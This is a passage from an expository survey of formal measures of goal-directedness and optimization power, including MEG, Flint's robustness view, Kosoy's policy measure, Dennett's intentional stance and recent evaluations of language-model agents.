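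Scott Garrabrant, another AI researcher, suggested dropping the last condition. Garrabrant's measure is the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would achieve a result as good as the system's. The disturbance is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, here in bits, of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The two blind mice now score 0, as they should, and the 80% mouse scores 0.32 bits. If a system makes things worse, its score is the disturbance needed to get back to the starting level, written as a negative number, so the mouse that always runs away scores −1.

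The formula gives the mouse that never misses an infinite score, because the divergence from a coin toss to certainty is infinite. Reversing the direction of the divergence gives that mouse 1 bit and the 80% mouse 0.28 bits. These are exactly the minimum amounts of information the task requires at each success rate, so a measure of effect and a measure of information can agree exactly in this small example.

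A commenter questioned whether the score should follow expected utility. Suppose somebody who wants money can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it, and the job pays more. The commenter asked why the robbery should count as less optimization when it is harder to pull off. The reply was that we may only want to give credit for useful optimization. For grading goal-directedness, usefulness seems a better measure than difficulty, since a person who takes the harder and less rewarding route isn't pursuing money more.

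Choosing the baseline is a deeper difficulty. In the airport example, it might be a driver who turns at random at each junction. The passenger expects the actual driver to reach the airport but doesn't expect random turns to lead there, so constructing the baseline means forgetting that the driver has a goal while remembering everything else about the city. *Meaning and Agency* (2023), which a commenter on *Optimisation measures* quotes, concludes that this requires identifying the agent beforehand. If so, we can't use optimization power to find agents, only to grade those we have already found.

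### Getting there from anywhere

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) avoids the baseline by asking what would happen if someone interfered with the system. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any point in a broad "basin of attraction" to a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with an estimate of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the estimate to bring its square closer to 2. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.41421. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The program doesn't recover from every change, though. If someone changes the estimate to −1, it heads for −1.41421 instead.

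A team of builders in a sealed site with materials and a blueprint also qualifies. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it up again, and the site still ends up with a house. Billiard balls don't qualify, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Testing for recovery also deals with luck better than scoring a single result does. A mouse that always goes left can reach cheese on the left by luck, but it will miss if someone moves the cheese to the right.

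Flint considers the whole system, including whatever is being changed, and doesn't assume that it divides into an agent and its surroundings. A tree grows towards its full size and recovers from losing branches, but it doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. Flint calls the extent to which a system divides in this way its duality. A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a new target. Altering a few memory cells can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no change that small will make a ball roll to a different spot in a valley.

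Flint's main measure is robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance a system can recover from and how large they can be. An observer has to specify the possible states, the target set and the disturbances to try. Flint gives no formula for combining the results into one number, so it is unclear how to rank a system that recovers from huge shoves in one direction against one that recovers from small shoves in twenty. The account also fits some optimizers badly, such as a program that solves for the best answer in a single algebraic step and so has no running estimate to disturb.

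### Comparing policies instead of outcomes

Yudkowsky noted that one can also ask how unlikely a randomly chosen plan is to do at least as well as a given one. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has developed a similar measure for policies instead of plans, most recently in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023).

The measure requires a utility function, a prior (probabilities for the environments the system might face) and a way of drawing policies at random. Kosoy's method favors policies that short programs can produce, with each extra bit of program length making a policy about half as likely. For a given goal, one version of the score is the negative logarithm of the share of random policies that achieve at least as much expected utility as the system's policy does. A similar version uses the length of the shortest program that does as well.

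Kosoy then subtracts the bits needed to describe the goal and the prior, and uses the goal and prior that give the highest result. Suppose the shortest program that plays chess as well as a certain machine is 50,000 bits long, and describing the rules, the aim of winning and the likely opponents takes 2,000 bits. The machine then scores at least 48,000 bits.

The subtraction rules out utility functions made to fit whatever a system did. For the chess machine, describing such a function would take about as many bits as describing the machine's policy, so the subtraction would leave almost nothing. A rock scores near zero for any goal because its policy of doing nothing is so simple. This measure handles arbitrary goals better than any other outcome-based measure.

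This measure also gives low scores to some systems that clearly pursue goals. A policy can never score much more than its own description length, and "go to the cheese" takes one line of code, so even a mouse that always reaches the cheese scores almost zero. The score seems to reflect sophistication more than persistence. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a given job.

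### Balls, bottle caps and livers

Any measure of outcomes has to account for things like the ball in a bowl, which reliably reach an outcome without seeming to pursue it. If we divide the bowl into 1,024 equally likely positions, the ball's arrival at the bottom scores 10 bits, as much as the perfect garden.

Flint accepts that the ball optimizes, but only weakly, because it recovers from changes in position or speed but little else. If someone puts a barrier in its way, it stops. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom would lift it over the barrier. On this view, the ball alone and the ball with the robot differ in degree. *Defining optimization* similarly calls cases like the ball alone "boring optimization", arguing that people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive.

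Another reply is to change the baseline to what gravity would do anyway, which gives the ball a score of 0 bits. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* makes a similar correction by subtracting a goal's "triviality", which depends on how easily random actions reach it. This seems right for the ball, but it would also lower the score of the blind agent that drifts into the corner. Accepting the correction means giving up part of the original claim that only the result matters.

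*Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against definitions on which a system optimizes something if there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Filan's example, which owes much to Abram Demski, is a lid on a bottle of water. If only one open bottle in 1,024 would still be full after a year, the lid achieves 10 bits of optimization power. Yet the lid is just a rigid object that somebody designed to keep water in.

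Yudkowsky's essay contains a possible answer. If a coin always comes up heads, we needn't suppose that it wants to, because "it always comes up heads" is a simpler description. The same goes for the lid. Filan concedes this but is uneasy about it, because a system might optimize badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its source code, and surely it would still be an optimizer.

Filan's other example, the liver, has no such simple description. Filan couldn't earn money without a working liver, and it is hard to imagine anything the liver could do instead that would raise Filan's bank balance much. By the definition, the liver is therefore optimizing the bank balance, which is absurd even though the liver is complex and its effect on the balance is real.

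Flint answers that the bottle has no tendency to recover. If a water molecule gets outside, nothing brings it back, and the target states are no fewer than the starting states. Flint also says that a person earning money in an economy is an optimizing system, but that asking whether the liver does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting. This avoids the absurd result, but it means grading the whole system, such as a mouse, a maze and cheese together. Someone who wants to know how goal-directed the mouse is needs a grade for the mouse alone.

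One commenter on Filan's essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, which would stay on the bottle in far more circumstances than an ordinary one. Another proposed that an optimizer must sense the state of something, have at least two options, and choose between them based on what it senses, in a way that tends to raise some quantity. By this test, an ordinary bottle cap isn't an optimizer because it senses nothing, and a liver doesn't optimize its owner's bank balance because it senses the blood but not the balance. This is probably the most convincing reply, but it makes the measure depend on information again, which the outcome view was meant to avoid.

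Filan wanted a definition based on a system's internal workings, and still knew of none when reviewing the essay later. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan adds the opposite problem, that a real optimizer can make no difference to the result. Suppose somebody stands by to carry the mouse to the cheese if it goes the wrong way. The mouse always runs straight there, so the helper never acts. But the mouse would have got the cheese even if it had moved at random, so it scores zero on a measure of the difference it makes.

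### Three ways to narrow down the world

The laws of physics are reversible, so two different detailed states of the universe can never turn into the same one. This means an optimizer can bring many starting points to one result only in part of the world, and something outside that part has to keep a trace of which starting point it was. A 2026 essay by Daniel C, which grew out of work with Aram Ebtekar on algorithmic thermodynamics, distinguishes three ways to do this. We can apply them to Yudkowsky's example of a switch that is equally likely to start at 0 or 1 and that saves the world if it ends up at 1.

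- The agent can force the switch to 1 without looking, and release at least one bit of entropy into the surroundings as waste heat.
- It can read the switch, record the position in a blank memory, and then set it to 1. The uncertainty has moved from the switch into the memory.
- It may already have the position in memory. The switch and the memory then hold one bit of entropy between them, because each reveals the other. Once the agent has used its record to set the switch to 1, the memory still holds that one bit, so the total hasn't changed.

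Optimization power is 1 bit in all three cases, but only the last two involve information about the switch. The physics therefore supports the claim that a system can secure an outcome without sensing anything. A ball in a bowl belongs with the first case, since it settles by turning its motion into heat. A theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd addresses how much more a system can achieve by sensing.

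Daniel C also argues that an agent's capacity to optimize is an objective fact about its physical state. Ordinary entropy depends on the probabilities that somebody assigns, but beliefs about a memory shouldn't change how much room it has. Algorithmic entropy uses the length of the shortest program that reproduces the state. If a memory of 1,000 cells has 600 in use, but a 50-bit program could reproduce their contents, the agent can compress the record and have about 950 cells free. If no shorter description exists, at most 400 cells can be free. The length depends slightly on the programming language, and someone still has to decide which detailed states to group together.

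Even so, free memory measures only what an agent could do. It doesn't depend on a preference order, so two agents with equally empty memories have the same capacity even if only one is pursuing a goal.

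## The case for asking how well a goal predicts behaviour

Supposing that a bottle's lid wants to keep the water in doesn't help us predict what the lid will do, but someone who thinks that a mouse wants cheese can predict which way it will run in a maze they have never seen before. We could therefore grade goal-directedness by how much better we predict a system's behaviour when we credit it with a goal.

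### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. In the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as designed, so almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

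In one of Dennett's examples, Mrs Gardner gets a telephone call from someone who is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. Anyone listening can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian who understood only physics could make the same prediction, but would have to calculate the car's movements through every junction on the way.

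For Dennett, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than behaving in ways that this strategy reliably predicts. One objection is that the strategy then works on everything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. Dennett replies that describing the lectern this way doesn't help us predict its behaviour, because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to match.

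Dennett also denies that this makes goals a matter of opinion. We can choose whether to use the strategy, but how well it works is an objective fact. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* rejects this conclusion.

The lectern example shows that a measure of this kind must test whether the goal predicts behaviour better than some alternative does. Researchers have tried two alternatives, mechanical reflexes and pure chance.

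### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare goal-based descriptions of a system with mechanical ones. They define an agent as a system that chooses the actions that best serve some goal, apart from occasional errors, and a device as a system that follows a rule linking inputs directly to outputs. A falling stone is a device, since a desire to reach the ground wouldn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a neural network that can play well just by reacting to the position. "It wants to win" is a much shorter description of that network than a mechanical one, which would be a huge list of numbers.

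The test uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. Before anyone sees the behaviour, "agent" and "device" each have a probability of one half. Afterwards,

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle was an agent, its goal was one of the balloons. If it was a device, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly ahead. There are 24 combinations of these, with four possible moves in each, so there are more than 10¹⁴ possible devices even before allowing for errors. The calculation averages over all the agents and, separately, over all the devices.

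The results below are negative natural logarithms of probabilities, so a lower number means a better prediction. Their unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

| What the triangle did | Predicted as a device | Predicted as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
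| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The gap of nearly 7 nats for the straight route makes "agent" over 900 times more likely than "device". Even the triangle that took the longer route counts as an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and simple reflexes would rarely have reached it.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent with a single fixed goal predicted this worse than a device did, at 92.1 nats against 64.5. When the researchers let the agent change its goal occasionally, its figure fell to 30.3. Whether the test favours an agent or a device therefore depends on which agents it includes. We might say that the triangle that turned at walls wanted to avoid them, but the test's four goals did not include avoiding walls.

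For the random triangle, giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which beats both descriptions. The test still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device, because it can only choose between the two. That probability also measures confidence, not how goal-directed the system is. If we watch for long enough, the probability that a system is an agent will approach 100% for a clumsy agent, just as it would for a skilful one.

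A more general version would count every computer program as a possible device and give shorter programs more weight. But a program can itself take a goal and work out the best actions, so every agent could also be described as a device by adding a fixed amount of code. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, which would give less weight to devices that describe agents in this way.

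### How MEG works

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), the measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well chance does. The calculation starts from a causal model, which sets out what directly affects what. For the mouse in the middle of its small grid, the cheese's side S affects the mouse's move D, and S and D together determine T, whether the mouse gets the cheese. We then hypothesise that D is a decision and that the mouse is trying to maximise a utility that depends on T, with +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

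We now need to know how a mouse with this goal would behave. If we assumed it always succeeds, a single mistake would rule out the goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore find the most random (highest-entropy) policy at each achievable level of success. At 80% success, this policy goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on. Another mouse might never err when the cheese is on the left and err 40% of the time when it is on the right. This mouse is equally successful but less random, and the goal doesn't explain why it favours one side.

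For a single decision, the most random policies all have the same form:

π(d|s) is proportional to e^(β × expected utility of d in s)

As in the calculation of relevant information, β sets how strongly utility influences the mouse's choice. The utility of getting the cheese is 2 higher than that of missing it, so the mouse goes the right way e^(2β) times as often as the wrong way. A success rate of 80% corresponds to β = ln 2, or about 0.69.

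Next we look for the policy in this family that best predicts the mouse's behaviour. A policy's score is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, so a perfect prediction scores zero. Suppose the mouse succeeds 80% of the time. A policy that succeeds 95% of the time scores 0.8 ln 0.95 + 0.2 ln 0.05, or −0.64, because it gives the mouse's errors so little probability. The policy that succeeds 80% of the time scores best, with 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50.

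Finally, we subtract the score for guessing, which is ln ½, or −0.69. The result is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. In general,

MEG = the highest average, over all β, of [log π(D|S) − log(1/number of options)]

| Success rate | Best-fitting β | MEG in nats | MEG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no upper limit | 0.69 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
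| 0% | no lower limit | 0.69 | 1 |

In bits, these are the same numbers as the mutual information between the cheese's side and the mouse's move.

For a series of decisions, a computer works backwards from the last one, raising β if the real system gets more utility than the model and lowering it if the system gets less, until the two utilities are equal. With the goal and the surroundings fixed, the system therefore affects MEG only through its expected utility. The lopsided mouse also scores 0.28 bits, although its errors follow a pattern. MEG is defined in terms of prediction, but for a known goal it in effect measures performance on an unusual scale.

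The first of three properties that MacDermott and colleagues prove is that MEG stays the same if we add a constant to the utility function or multiply it by any nonzero number. Simpler measures lack this property. If we fixed β at 1, we would expect a mouse with this goal to succeed 88% of the time, but 98% if we doubled the utilities. A perfect mouse would then seem more goal-directed because we had written its goal in larger numbers. A commenter pointed out a similar fault in the "explainability" score in *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness*, which measures how far the chosen action falls short of the best one, as a fraction of the best one's value. If the two actions are worth 1 and 2, the shortfall is a half, but adding 8 to both values reduces it to a tenth.

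MEG also has fixed bounds. It is zero for a system that acts at random, and it can't exceed the sum of log(number of options) over the decisions. A system reaches that maximum if it follows the only best policy for the goal, or the only worst one. Suppose a mouse faces four passages, two of which lead to cheese. Even if it always takes the same one of those two, it scores 1 bit instead of the maximum of 2, because half of random choices would have done as well. This seems right, since success is weaker evidence of a goal when there are many ways to succeed.

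Finally, a system scores zero for any goal that it can't influence. If we propose that the mouse wants rain tomorrow, every policy does equally well, so the goal predicts nothing beyond chance.

### When nobody knows the goal

We may suspect that a system is pursuing something without knowing what. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommendation algorithm that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown way. In such cases they choose a set of target variables, calculate MEG for every utility function over those variables, and take the highest score. They advise against including the system's own actions among the targets, because any fixed behaviour would then fit some utility function perfectly. For the mouse, with T as the target, there are only three kinds of goal to try: getting the cheese, avoiding it, and not caring.

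They also prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, its MEG is at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. If a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, for example, someone looking for signs of a goal about next week can look at how it affects tomorrow.

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. Wind sometimes moves it one extra square up. It gains 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. When the goal was unknown, they used a small neural network to represent possible utility functions and adjusted it to find the one that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

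In one experiment, the agent made a growing share of its moves at random. When 10% were random, its MEG was 2.4 nats for the known goal and 26.1 for the best-fitting unknown one. At 50%, the values were 0.2 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1. The large gap at 10% is consistent with MEG for a known goal depending only on expected utility. Random moves beside a cliff greatly reduce the reward, and a much less purposeful agent could have got the same low reward.

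The other experiment used agents that always acted optimally, but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | MEG, known goal (nats) | MEG, unknown goal (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that MEG for the known goal falls as the task gets easier, although it rises slightly at the end. The scores for an unknown goal stay high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal that rewards only those squares predicts its route better than the real goal does. With one goal square, the score for an unknown goal should be at least as high as the score for the known goal, if the network can represent the real goal. The measured score was lower because the search can miss the best utility function, so the score it finds is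 only a lower bound on the true score.

### Objections to MEG

A system that always runs away from the cheese scores as high on MEG as one that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that the performance is accidental, and reliable failure is no more accidental than reliable success. An AI system that consistently did the opposite of what people wanted would still be goal-directed.

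MEG also grows with the number of decisions and the number of options. A mouse that makes two perfect left-or-right decisions can score 2 bits, while one decision gives at most 1. If we record that the mouse could also have stayed put or turned back in a single decision, getting the cheese every time scores 2 bits instead of 1, although the mouse behaves exactly as before. The defence is that MEG measures evidence, and a longer record of good choices among more options is stronger evidence of a goal. This is reasonable, but it means that a high score may reflect how much we have seen of a system rather than how strongly it pursues anything. Dividing by the maximum score would remove the effect of extra decisions, but we would still have to list the options.

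A more serious objection is that MEG depends only on what a system does in the circumstances where we observe it. *Discovering Agents*, a 2023 paper by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, describes a rock that happens to be the best size for reducing the flow of water through a pipe. If someone widened the pipe, the rock would not adapt. Similarly, if the cheese is on the left in every trial, the mouse that always goes left gets the full 1 bit, even though it would still go left if someone moved the cheese.

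MacDermott and colleagues accept the point. They note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move takes them to different parts of the environment. They suggest calculating MEG after deliberately changing the environment, but leave this to future work. Kenton and colleagues define agents by how they adapt to such changes, but their method gives only a yes-or-no answer. It also requires someone to label certain variables as "mechanisms", and different labels can change whether it identifies an agent in essentially the same model.

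Chance is also a weak baseline. A thermostat that always responds correctly gets the maximum score, although a mechanical rule predicts its behaviour equally well. The same is true of a mouse that reflexively turns towards the smell of cheese. MEG shows that the goal predicts behaviour better than guessing does, which is less than Dennett required when he ruled out the lectern.

Finally, an average chess player who loses every game to a world champion is obviously trying to win, and we can predict many of their moves on that basis. But if only winning has value, they do no better than someone who moves at random. MEG for winning is then about zero, so it can't distinguish a player who is unable to win from one who isn't trying to.

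### Separating direction from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. Tom Everitt also worked on MEG, but this paper criticises MEG and similar measures for treating performance as goal-directedness. It defines goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

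GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. Random pairs average 15 centimetres, the model could average 17 if it made full use of its abilities, and it actually averages 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that was worse at measuring blocks but made full use of its abilities would score 1, even if its towers were shorter than the first model's.

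The researchers tested the parts of the task separately to find out what each model could do. Blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and a model could measure them any number of times, though readings were typically off by about 10%. The researchers first asked each model only to find the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They used these errors to simulate, 10,000 times, which tower the model would have built if it had measured just as carefully during the full task. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, building those towers despite random disturbances and distracting text, and doing everything together.

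The study covered eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers could not rule out that these two made full use of theirs. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got three readings between 9.6 and 10.3 centimetres, too close to rank given measurement errors of about a centimetre. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but it built the towers without doing so, and they were not the best possible.

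Everitt and colleagues checked whether the longer text of the full task was confusing the models. When they took the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, the models generally did better than on the full task, so length wasn't the main cause of their shortfall. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still fell well short of what it could do.

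The goal-directedness scores differed from plain performance. No model was perfect at planning and building towers, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built as well during the full task as they did in isolation. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building in isolation but no better than the others at the full task, so it scored lower. The models also ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not only the task.

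This method relies on models trying harder in the short tests. If a model also measures carelessly when measuring is its only task, the researchers will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. A shortfall could also reflect a competing goal, since developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly. The score therefore measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

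### Looking for beliefs inside a model

A system can also fail because it is mistaken about its surroundings. If a mouse runs to the wrong side because it thinks the cheese is there, it is still pursuing cheese. Dennett's strategy allows for this by crediting a system with beliefs as well as desires, but MEG scores actions by their real results.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks for beliefs inside the model, whereas Dennett's *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that we can predict in this way as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". The researchers studied GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, as it moved one square at a time towards a goal in simulated mazes. The mazes were 7 to 15 squares wide, and each had one of six wall densities. The model received a complete map as text, so it did not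 have to explore.

They first tested behaviour by running the model 10 times on each of 300 mazes. It chose the best move less often as the mazes grew larger and more cluttered. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, so the model did not depend on the particular layout. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time. The researchers conjecture that it learned from its training data that keys usually matter in games. An observer who knew only the official goal would not have predicted this bias.

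To look for beliefs, the researchers trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned about its next move, the probe identified the contents of about 75% of squares correctly. It located the model and the goal to within two squares of their true positions on average. The researchers then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

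That figure needs some caution. Two of the four moves are often equally good, so some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by chance. Across all moves, the real maze also fitted the model's choices better than the single most likely reconstruction. The reconstruction fitted better only when the researchers allowed several possible positions for the model and the goal.

They also looked for plans by using another probe to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity at a single stage. After the model had reasoned, the probe got the next move right 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before it had reasoned, the figure was only 42%, but the probe did better on longer sequences. It got all of the first five moves right 7% of the time, against about 0.1% for guessing.

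A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, the researchers replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the maps had no effect on the model's moves. They could change its behaviour only by altering all the layers at once, and only at the text describing the maze or just before the model gave its answer. The reconstructed maps help to explain the model's mistakes, but the experiments have not established that the model uses them to choose its moves.

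## The case that every grade depends on the observer's description

A mouse's MEG score can rise just because an observer lists more options for it. Relativists about goal-directedness think every grade has this problem, because someone must first decide what the system is, what it can do and what counts as success. A different decision can give a different grade.

### Four decisions before any measurement

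Abel and colleagues start from a four-part definition of agency taken largely from Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. They argue that checking any of these requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle. The four choices together make up a "reference frame".

The observer's role is easiest to see in drawing the system's boundary. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, we could count a stick as part of the person wielding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. The observer also has to decide what counts as a source of action. A bird flapping its wings seems to act, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over does not. Turning that intuition into a test requires choosing which causes and effects to model, and Kenton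 and colleagues acknowledge that their method for discovering agents depends on this choice. Finally, the observer needs some principle for excluding silly goals, since every system behaves as if it had some goal.

Whether a system adapts also depends on the description, though less obviously. A mouse that follows the rule "go to the cheese" changes direction when the cheese moves. Someone who counts changes of direction would say that the mouse adapts, but someone who counts only changes of rule would say that it doesn't, because the rule stays the same. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh similarly argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

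Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical, and leave a mathematical definition of frames and a formal proof to later work. Their examples do show that the verdict on a system can change with the frame. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, a stronger claim that is harder to accept. Someone who says that the falling wall is acting has probably chosen a worse description than someone who says that the wrecking ball hit it. Dennett's idea of preferring the description that predicts or explains most would account for this. Abel and colleagues mention his principle, but leave open whether it or any other is defensible.

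Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. One of their arguments is that MEG cannot capture how two mice respond to each other, because it treats everything outside a mouse as circumstances with fixed probabilities. If two mice compete for the same cheese and move at the same moment, the best move for each depends on what the other does, so the causal diagram contains a loop and MEG cannot be calculated. We can treat the second mouse as part of the fixed environment, but then we miss the rivalry. Game theory can model the interaction, but the observer has to say whether the mice are cooperating or competing, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

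Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to work out from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that goals have no single internal signature, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. The experiment is narrow, though. Anyone could tell the networks apart by testing them on examples from both tasks, so the result is evidence against reading goals directly from raw weights, but only weak evidence against measuring behaviour.

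### Where the agent ends

Samengo equates goal-directed behaviour with a fall in entropy. Entropy stays constant in a complete description of the universe because the laws of physics are reversible, so goals appear only when an observer's description leaves something out.

Samengo's main example is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that guards a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules pass from right to left but never back. Suppose there are ten molecules, each equally likely to start on either side. The gas begins with 10 bits of entropy about which side its molecules are on and ends with none, as if it wanted to shrink into the left chamber. But the demon has recorded where each molecule started, so its initially blank memory now holds 10 bits. The gas has a goal if we draw the boundary around it alone, but the goal disappears if we include the demon, because the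 total entropy is then 10 bits throughout.

Information requirements depend on the boundary in the same way. The mouse that always gets the cheese takes in 1 bit from its surroundings. If we count the mouse and the cheese as one system, it takes in 0 bits, because nothing outside it matters. Two mice that both run to the same piece of cheese use 1 bit each, but the pair also uses only 1 bit, because a single fact determines both moves. So we can't get a group's grade by adding up its members' grades.

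The boundary matters even for computer programs, where we know exactly how everything works. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that plays video games and shrinks each screen image before using it. We could treat the shrinking as part of the program or as part of the game. The program does the same thing either way, but the best possible policy and the reward it achieves can change. A random number generator raises a similar problem. A mouse that tosses a coin to choose a side uses 0 bits if we treat the coin as part of the mouse, but 1 bit if we treat it as part of the surroundings, because the mouse's moves then follow it exactly.

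Not everything about an agent depends on its boundary. Jiang also identifies a quantity that doesn't, the average reward of a fixed policy from given starting conditions. Anyone can estimate it by running the system many times and recording the results, without deciding where the agent ends. A mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time does so wherever we draw its boundary. We still have to agree that cheese is what matters, and comparing the 80% with a baseline requires further choices.

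Samengo doesn't think that all boundaries are equally good either. If the demon works only on some days, "the gas wants to shrink" predicts poorly on the others. An observer who sees purpose everywhere will also predict badly. The observer chooses the boundary, but the gas's behavior determines how well the resulting description predicts. Samengo's definition is also very loose, since any fall in entropy qualifies. A pond that freezes ends up in fewer states than it started with, but few people would say that it had a goal. A stricter definition would give the observer less freedom.

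### Which changes of description alter the number

Some changes of description don't affect the task minimum. Let S be the part of the state that affects success, such as which side the cheese is on, and let N be any other detail, such as whether a lamp is on. We can show that adding N to the description doesn't change the minimum.

Any policy that works for S alone still works when we add N, because it can ignore N. It uses the same number of bits and succeeds as often as before, so the extra detail can't raise the minimum. To see that it can't lower it either, take any policy that responds to both S and N. The information it uses splits into two parts:

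I(S,N;A) = I(S;A) + I(N;A|S)

The last term is the information that the action carries about N once we know S, and it is never negative. Averaging the policy over N gives one that depends only on S, succeeds just as often and uses I(S;A) bits, which is no more than the original policy used. The minimum is therefore the same in both descriptions. For a series of decisions, the proof also requires that N has no effect on how S changes.

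Information used, by contrast, can rise when we add a variable to the description. If a mouse squeaks whenever a lamp is on, adding the lamp to the description doubles the information used from 1 bit to 2. Listing more options doesn't raise the task minimum either, although it raises MEG. Suppose we list staying put as an option. In any policy that uses it, we can replace it with a coin toss between left and right, which uses no more bits and succeeds at least as often.

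Merging states is safe only if the same actions work equally well in all of them. Suppose the cheese is at one of eight spots and we describe only whether it is on the left or the right. A policy based on this description can find the cheese at most one time in four, so the number of bits needed for perfect success is undefined. We could switch to the easier goal of reaching the correct side, but that takes 1 bit rather than the 3 needed to find the cheese.

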